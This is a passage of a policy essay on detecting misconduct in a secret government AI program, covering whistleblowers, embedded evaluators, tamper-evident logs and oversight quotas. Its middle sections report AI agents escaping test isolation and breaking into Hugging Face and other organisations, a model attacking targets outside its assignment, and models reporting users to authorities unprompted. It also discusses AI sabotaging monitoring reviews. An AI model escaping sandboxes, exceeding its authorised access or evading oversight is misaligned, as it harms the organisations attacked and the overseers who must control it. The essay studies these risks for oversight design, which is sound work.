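The history supports most of the first premise. Abuses came to light through an insider (Thomas Tamm), records (the FBI's files in Media, Pennsylvania), and a technician at an outside company (Mark Klein). But the number of people involved in a program was by itself a poor predictor of whether it would be exposed, as the long secrecy of COINTELPRO showed.

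### How many people AI could replace

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

These figures suggest that a secret program could need far fewer people. If AI cut a program from 3,000 insiders to 30, the simple exposure formula would put the five-year chance of a leak at 1.5 percent instead of 78 percent. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and neither figure measures how many employees the company could do without. Writing software is also different from running an intelligence operation. The figures are better evidence that staffing needs are falling than of how small a classified effort could be today.

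AI use may also spread before it narrows. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a department-wide portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). But ordinary users of such a portal see only its answers to their own questions, so they would be unlikely to notice an illegal program elsewhere.

### Data centers and suppliers

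A frontier model also needs a great deal of equipment, which is hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt dangerous AI development. They argue that checking compliance is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Investigators could trace the chips through suppliers, electricity use and whistleblowers. A secret American project would involve chipmakers, builders and power companies, whose employees might talk.

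*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper, is less encouraging. Scher notes that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. He cites an estimate that developers had found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models using the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips. Proving an idea at full scale takes far more equipment. He also considers AI systems much harder to detect than human researchers, because anyone can copy them.

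Scher is writing about rival governments, whose spy agencies would look for a hidden project. American citizens would have no such help in learning about their own government's project.

Seeing a data center also reveals little about what runs inside it. Klein became suspicious because he could see equipment copying Internet traffic into a locked room. A technician who replaces a faulty AI chip sees the same chip whether the system is translating weather reports or reading Americans' email. And an agency that uses a company's model instead of training its own could run it in a publicly known data center. Suppliers are therefore more likely to reveal that a project exists than that it is doing something wrong.

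### Employees and companies that object

AI researchers are more used to dissenting in public than most intelligence officers are. Some AI company staff did so in an open letter in July 2026, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and called for a pause in AI development. Soon afterwards, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were hampering safety work, according to América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto*. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, said he worried about letting the laboratories regulate themselves.

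If agencies hired from these companies, or relied on their staff under contract, they would bring in people with a habit of objecting, which seriously weakens the pessimistic argument. But an employee who signs an open letter risks his job, while one who discloses classified information risks prison. Officials also choose who gets access, and they could exclude anyone who has signed such a letter. The dissent so far has been mostly about risks that outsiders can already read about, so it does not show that the same people would reveal a secret.

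Companies can object too. Anthropic's refusal made a dispute over domestic surveillance public before anyone had reported any such surveillance. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK did nothing similar in 30 years. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

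A company can enforce such a term only if it can see how the government uses its model, which is much harder on a classified network. The June memorandum also makes it riskier for a company to object, because it directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). According to Carahsoft's summary, vendors also may not disable or modify a system in use without federal approval. This rule protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their equipment, but it also takes away a company's simplest way to stop an abuse.

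### AI systems that might refuse or report

Replacing employees with AI would do less to protect a secret if the AI also objected. Companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, and a few models have gone further in tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities or the press to apparent fraud when testers gave it email access and told it to act boldly.

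The Pentagon has shown some interest in models that refuse less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the language, but even if that is true, someone at the department had wanted it.

Copies of a model also tend to respond alike. A staff of 3,000 may include one person with a stricter conscience than the rest, but 3,000 copies of a model trained to comply will probably all comply. This similarity could help the public if the developers had trained the model to refuse illegal surveillance, because officials could not simply pass the job to a more willing copy.

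A model that reported its users could mistake a lawful operation for a crime because it would have only the documents it was given, as a junior employee with access to one compartment might. It would also be an unreliable source about a concealed safety failure if the failure were its own dishonesty.

### Reporters and plaintiffs

Secrecy makes reporting harder, but reporters have already learned a fair amount about classified AI. The BBC's sources described how Maven used Claude. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures.

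Litigation has also produced documents. *The Intercept*, working with a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under FOIA and obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts, including one for OpenAI's work on classified networks. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages, and Biddle was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

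The papers were also hard to interpret. *The Intercept* had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the one with the refusal clause was final. Hours later, after *The Intercept* contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer.

The reporters knew what to request because the Pentagon had announced the contracts. Reporters would have no such clue about an unannounced project. Hickok also sees no way to obtain the NSA's test criteria or results through FOIA.

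People harmed by an AI system may have even less evidence of it than the targets of a wiretap. In 2018 the ACLU accused Facebook of letting employers show job advertisements only to men. The ACLU's lawyer explained why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* uses the case to show how secrecy around algorithms obstructs civil rights claims. At an intelligence agency, official secrecy could make this problem worse. A traveler whom a secret system flagged as dangerous would know only that officials kept stopping him.

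Companies that sell the same models to the public can still face ordinary lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such a suit could uncover a safety failure in a model the government also uses, without involving classified records.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, makes the argument about expertise in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy that surrounds national security work, and the inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its developers often cannot explain. An inspector general or a member of Congress may get past the secrecy and still be unable to tell why the system chose a target or put someone on a list. Deeks thinks this makes it harder for Congress, the courts and the agencies' own lawyers to check that officials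 are using AI lawfully and competently.

The surveillance court's experience supports her. The NSA misdescribed its alert list to the judges for almost three years, and later explained that nobody at the agency had fully understood the system. A frontier model is much harder to understand than that system, which was ordinary software.

But many abuses require little technical knowledge to recognize. The CIA's inspector general didn't need engineering training to see that interrogators were using too much water. If an official orders an AI system to search Americans' messages without a warrant, the order is illegal no matter how the system works. Deeks's argument is strongest for concealed safety failures and hidden loyalties, where the evidence may be in how the model behaves under unusual conditions rather than in anyone's instructions.

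Governments can also hire experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, reported in September on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a full simulation with some safeguards off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. Much of the comparable expertise in Washington belongs to the NSA, which would be poorly placed to judge its own conduct.

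Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November to investigate the AI companies. Divided government helped the Church Committee, but that committee took about 16 months, and the Senate's study of CIA interrogations took more than five years. Robinson, the former OpenAI safety chief, said new generations of models were now arriving weeks apart. The agency could have replaced the system many times before a similar inquiry reported.

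### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, repeatedly entered systems without permission. These incidents happened at companies, mostly during testing or training, and they show who tends to notice when an AI system does something its owner did not intend. They cannot show how officials would behave if they had something to hide, because they did not involve classified programs or deliberate abuses.

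The largest was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had escaped from isolation during a test of their hacking skills.

Other incidents came out in different ways:

- OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to Australian Medicare files in June.
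- Google confirmed an incident from May after a press report.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, going back to April.

The UK institute found further unauthorized behavior, but in its own tests, before it could harm anyone.

The delays ranged from days to a few months, far shorter than the median of seven years for the intelligence abuses. The shorter delays are encouraging, but the list leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Outsiders also played a large part in disclosure. The victim disclosed the Hugging Face attack before the owner of the agents had traced it, and a press report came before Google's confirmation.

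The Hugging Face attack is also a good test of the claim that machine logs would make AI abuses easier to discover. An AI system can record every instruction it receives and every action it takes, whereas the managers of MKUltra kept much of what they knew off paper. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This left an unusually full record, but OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If any of the other 500 or so agents raised an alarm, it did not reach the right people in time. The logs helped investigators once they knew where to look, as the family jewels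 did in 1975.

In a classified effort, the people with the most reason to hide an abuse might also control the logs. CIA officers destroyed the interrogation tapes, and deleting a log is easier. Officials could also keep the logs but classify every entry.

Some of the ways these incidents came out would survive classification better than others. A company or hospital that an agency's AI agents had broken into could still detect the intrusion, but it might not identify the intruder. A foreign government that was breached might prefer not to admit it. British testers could publish what they found in a commercial model, but the NSA's testing standard is secret. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An intelligence agency that traced such an attack to its own agents could classify the finding, and the victim might never learn who was responsible.

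## Proposals for detecting misconduct in a classified AI effort

Most current proposals for overseeing AI concern companies' ordinary work, and only some would help in a classified program.

### A whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central whistleblower office for the AI industry, modeled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Employees could send it tips through a lawyer or an online platform, anonymously if they wished. The office would investigate, and if a tip led to a penalty, the employee would receive a share of it. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent, but Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because insiders may be giving up very well-paid careers. The office would also advise people who were unsure whether they had seen a violation.

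Such an office would solve the problem with the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, which stalled in her own office. But it would fail in the same way if the president could fire its head, or if agencies could choose which of its staff had access to their classified programs.

The recommendations were not designed for cleared staff, and some suit them better than others. An agency that breaks the law usually pays no fine, so there would be no money to share with the whistleblower. Congress could offer a fixed award instead. Contractors could still be fined.

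Protecting employees who report misconduct is harder. Beri and Baker want a ban on retaliation like the one in the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform. For cleared employees, the worst retaliation is often the loss of a clearance, which can end a career. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have been very reluctant to review the reasons for clearance decisions.

Anonymity may be impossible in a small compartment. If 30 people are on the access list and a complaint mentions a particular meeting, the agency can probably work out who wrote it. The complainant also can't describe classified work to an uncleared lawyer or on a public website.

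The SEC's whistleblower office received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and critics say its staff of 30 to 50 people is far too small. A similar office for a classified AI effort would get many fewer tips, but its staff could not check them without access to the relevant compartments.

The advice service would transfer best. An employee who knows only one part of a program often has nobody to ask whether it is legal, and cleared lawyers at the office could tell him. Officials could give him the service's phone number when they read him into the program.

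The office would still have to wait for complaints. Scher suggests ways to prompt them, though he was writing about an international ban on some AI research. Leaders could order staff to report violations; Scher cites James Schlesinger's 1973 order, which produced the family jewels. They could also require at least five employees in different divisions to sign statements that no prohibited work is under way. An agency could use similar statements to certify that a program obeys the law. If only one manager understood the program, five employees could not honestly sign, but a dishonest manager could find five who would sign out of loyalty or ignorance.

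### Whistleblower bills and state laws

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would prohibit employers from punishing employees and independent contractors who report AI dangers to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or their own managers. Workers who lost their jobs for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue. Those who won would get their jobs back with double back pay, and workers could not sign these rights away.

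The bill protects people who report lawbreaking or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the coverage of dangers as the bill's most important feature, because many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 uses the same standard, but it covers only government employees and excludes the main intelligence agencies.

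The bill would do little for classified work, which it never mentions. It covers only a "lawful act", so it would not protect someone who gave secrets to an uncleared regulator. Its definition of an employer also seems aimed at businesses, not agencies. An engineer at an AI company with a Pentagon contract could tell a senator in unclassified terms that something was wrong, but to share the details he would still have to use the 1998 procedure, which begins with an inspector general. Listeners may learn little from such a hint, as Ron Wyden's warnings about the Patriot Act show.

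Congress had not passed the bill by November 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defense bill's future as uncertain.

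State laws cover even less of a classified program. California's SB 53 protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, which, according to Sayidali and colleagues, means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An illegal surveillance program would not normally meet that test. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed whom the law protects. It now covers employees whose job involves managing the most serious safety risks, so a technician like Mark Klein would probably not qualify.

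### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, explained the reasoning in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model alone reveals nothing about those procedures.

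Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a method in which the developer makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or disprove them from the inside and publish their assessment. The Senate's study of CIA interrogations similarly checked the agency's claims against its cables. Employee-level access would also help evaluators learn whom to ask, which Snider and Fenn didn't know at the NSA.

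So far the companies have largely chosen their own evaluators. The first one Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

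Anthropic has also given six people from METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people probably can't do a full audit, but they can still find something important. Fine's staff came across the exigent letters while examining files in only four field offices.

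On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo has a stake in its own case for embedded evaluators, since it now does this work.

Contact with outside evaluators may already be risky for employees. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with such evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. In a classified program, a similar disagreement could lead to prosecution.

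Evaluators at a company might catch a hidden loyalty that its developers had trained into a model. Without clearances, they could not follow the model onto a classified network to see what officials asked it to do. They would also work on premises the company controlled, much as the Senate's staff worked on premises the CIA controlled.

A law could make such access compulsory. Scher's model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organizations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,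 2026) reports that in November one of the bill's two authors, Representative Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

### The auditor in the White House accord

President Trump and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord.

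An outside auditor could report a problem that a company's executives would prefer to hide. But the company would choose the auditor, and no law requires it to have one. Dyck and colleagues' data on corporate fraud suggest that the legal duty matters, because auditors exposed a much larger share of frauds after new standards gave them more responsibility.

The accord is also an agreement with companies. An auditor could approve OpenAI's controls without ever learning how the NSA used its model.

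### Logs that officials cannot quietly change

Scher's list of ways to check compliance includes keeping records for inspectors and running monitoring software on researchers' computers, which outside inspectors would oversee. Agencies already run similar software to catch leakers, but here the outside inspectors could read the results without asking the agency for them.

Officials could still alter or delete entries unless the log was tamper-evident. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. The computer calculates the code for each new entry from that entry and the code before it:

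*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the newest entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the new code. Every night the agency sends the latest code to an inspector general or a congressional committee. If someone later deletes entry 500, every code from that point on changes and no longer matches the overseers' copies. The codes don't reveal the entries' contents, so overseers could store them without seeing secrets. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this way of linking records in 1991, to stop people from backdating documents.

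This would only partly address the problem of destroyed records, such as the MKUltra files and the interrogation tapes. Overseers could use the codes to prove that log entries are missing, but not to recover them, so they would also need their own copy of the log. Officials could still hide an operation by running a second copy of the model with logging switched off.

Someone also has to read the entries. The Hugging Face attack alone left far more messages than a few inspectors could read. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen a laboratory's code and research documents and tell inspectors only about possible violations, which would also protect secrets. He says inspectors would have to make sure that the system examined everything it should, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review itself.

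### Minimum numbers of overseers

Senator Jay Rockefeller complained in 2003 that he could not evaluate the NSA's surveillance without consulting his staff or a lawyer. Congress could prevent a repeat by specifying who must, at a minimum, have access to any secret AI program. For example, it could cut off a program's funding unless all members of both intelligence committees, four of their staff and two independent engineers had access.

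The nearest existing rule requires the Defense Department to report to the defense committees every year on its special access programs, the department's most restricted category. For some of these programs, the secretary can waive the normal report and tell only the senior member of each party on each committee. An AI quota with a similar exception would fail in the most important cases.

Officials could also meet a quota while disclosing little. In 1948 the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees learned that telegrams were being intercepted, but apparently not that some of them were Americans' telegrams. The engineers would help because they could ask what the system did with messages it wasn't supposed to keep.

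Some members of Congress want to concentrate this expertise in a new body. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help assess incidents, but a caucus has no power to demand documents. Democrats have also discussed a select or joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite reports that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions.

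Legislators who lack access can question contractors instead. But according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Trump has told contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with the White House on handling them. The White House would then know what Congress suspected before Congress had an answer.

### Declassification deadlines

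A commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed in 1997 that secrets expire after ten years unless an agency specifically renewed them, and that very few last beyond thirty. Current rules set a limit of 25 years, with exemptions that intelligence agencies use heavily.

For AI, Congress could set a shorter period and require someone outside the agency to approve each extension. It could also require early publication of a few facts, such as how many secret AI programs exist and how many serious incidents overseers have recorded. The 2015 rule on releasing surveillance court opinions helped reveal the FBI's improper searches, which suggests that such requirements can work.

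A deadline for releasing records applies only to what officials have written down and kept, and they may meet it with heavily censored documents that reveal almost nothing.

### AI systems that report wrongdoing

An agency's AI could report suspected abuses itself. Its developers would train it to recognize certain violations, such as a search of Americans' messages without the required approval, and allow it to report them only to the inspector general, whose staff would decide whether each report was right. Sending reports to the press would be much riskier, because nobody would check them first.

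Claude Opus 4 tried to report fraud in staged tests, which shows that a model can report misconduct, but the tests did not measure how often it would accuse honest people. In a 2025 simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, an earlier Claude model running a vending-machine business mistook a routine $2 daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

Even a very accurate model would raise mostly false alarms if abuses were rare. Suppose it handles a million tasks a month, ten of which are abuses. It correctly reports nine of the abuses and wrongly reports one lawful task in a thousand. The inspector general would receive about 1,000 false reports and nine true ones each month.

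That might be manageable, since each member of a staff of 40 would have about 25 reports to check every month. Beri and Baker similarly point out that offices already sift through thousands of useless tips from people, and that it matters more that few false reports lead to penalties. But the false alarm rate in this example is assumed, and a staff that expects every report to be wrong may dismiss the nine that are right.

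Officials could also divide the work so that no copy of the model saw enough to recognize an abuse. One copy could translate messages, a second could sort them by name and a third could summarize them. The NSA kept its employees ignorant of SHAMROCK in much the same way. Officials could instead train the model to stop reporting abuses, unless overseers tested it regularly.

### Would any of this have caught SHAMROCK?

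One manager at a time was responsible for SHAMROCK, no congressional committee understood it, and the companies were willing to cooperate. The table gives the earliest year each proposal might have exposed the program to an overseer, and the most likely reason for failure.

| Proposal | How it might have worked | Earliest year | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower office and legal protection | A company lawyer or clerk reports the arrangement | 1945 | Loyalty to the company or the government |
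| Embedded evaluators | They notice the daily handover of telegrams | 1945 | The company keeps government work off limits |
| Accord auditor | The auditor warns the company's board | 1945 | The executives had already agreed to it |
| Minimum numbers of overseers | Engineers ask which telegrams the NSA keeps | 1952 | Officials leave the program off their list |
| Ten-year declassification | The Army's memoranda become public | 1955 | The agency renews the secrecy |
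| Readable logs | They show searches for Americans' names | Early 1960s | No overseer knows the system exists |
| AI that reports wrongdoing | The system sorting the telegrams alerts the inspector general | Early 1960s | Officials tell it the program is authorized |

The whistleblower office perhaps had the best chance. In 1945 the companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, so several people outside the government knew about the plan and thought it unwise. But they owed their clients confidentiality and may not have wanted to report them. The clerks who handed over the telegrams had no such duty, but they might not have known anything was wrong.

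Embedded evaluators would not have needed a lead from the NSA, a large advantage over the logs and the quota. But the companies were willing participants and would have had strong reasons to limit what the evaluators saw. An inspector with a legal right of entry, like those at nuclear plants, would have been much harder to keep out. A thirty-year limit on secrecy would have barely helped, because the program became public in its thirtieth year anyway.

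### The security objection

Critics of wider access argue that every additional person with access is someone a foreign government could recruit, and that overseers have leaked before. They can point to the leak of the Pike report in 1976. In 2018 James Wolfe, a former security director of the Senate intelligence committee, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

The simple exposure formula can roughly estimate how much overseers add to the risk of espionage. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of passing secrets to a foreign power, and Congress adds 60 overseers to a program of 3,000 people, the chance that at least one person does so within five years rises only from 77.7 to 78.3 percent. In a program of 30, it rises from 1.5 to 4.4 percent. The objection is therefore strongest for the smallest programs, which are also the least likely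 to have an insider who speaks up.

Supporters of oversight can answer that the worst known American spies of recent decades, such as Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, were trusted agency officers. More reporting could also improve security. Grassley's bill protects people who report abuses and people who report weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

The other worry is that oversight would slow the program. Jay Clayton, who runs the Super Intelligence Force, has stressed the danger of not being first. Briefing overseers takes engineers away from building, and clearing an outside expert can take months. But most of these proposals don't require anyone's permission before work begins. Overseers can read a log or investigate a complaint while the program continues, much as resident inspectors monitor a nuclear plant while it produces electricity.

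How much access an overseer gets can also depend on the task. The most valuable thing to steal is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An overseer checking for illegal surveillance needs to read officials' instructions to the model but does not need the weights. Someone looking for a hidden loyalty in the model would have to test it, but could do so inside the agency's facility, without taking a copy away.
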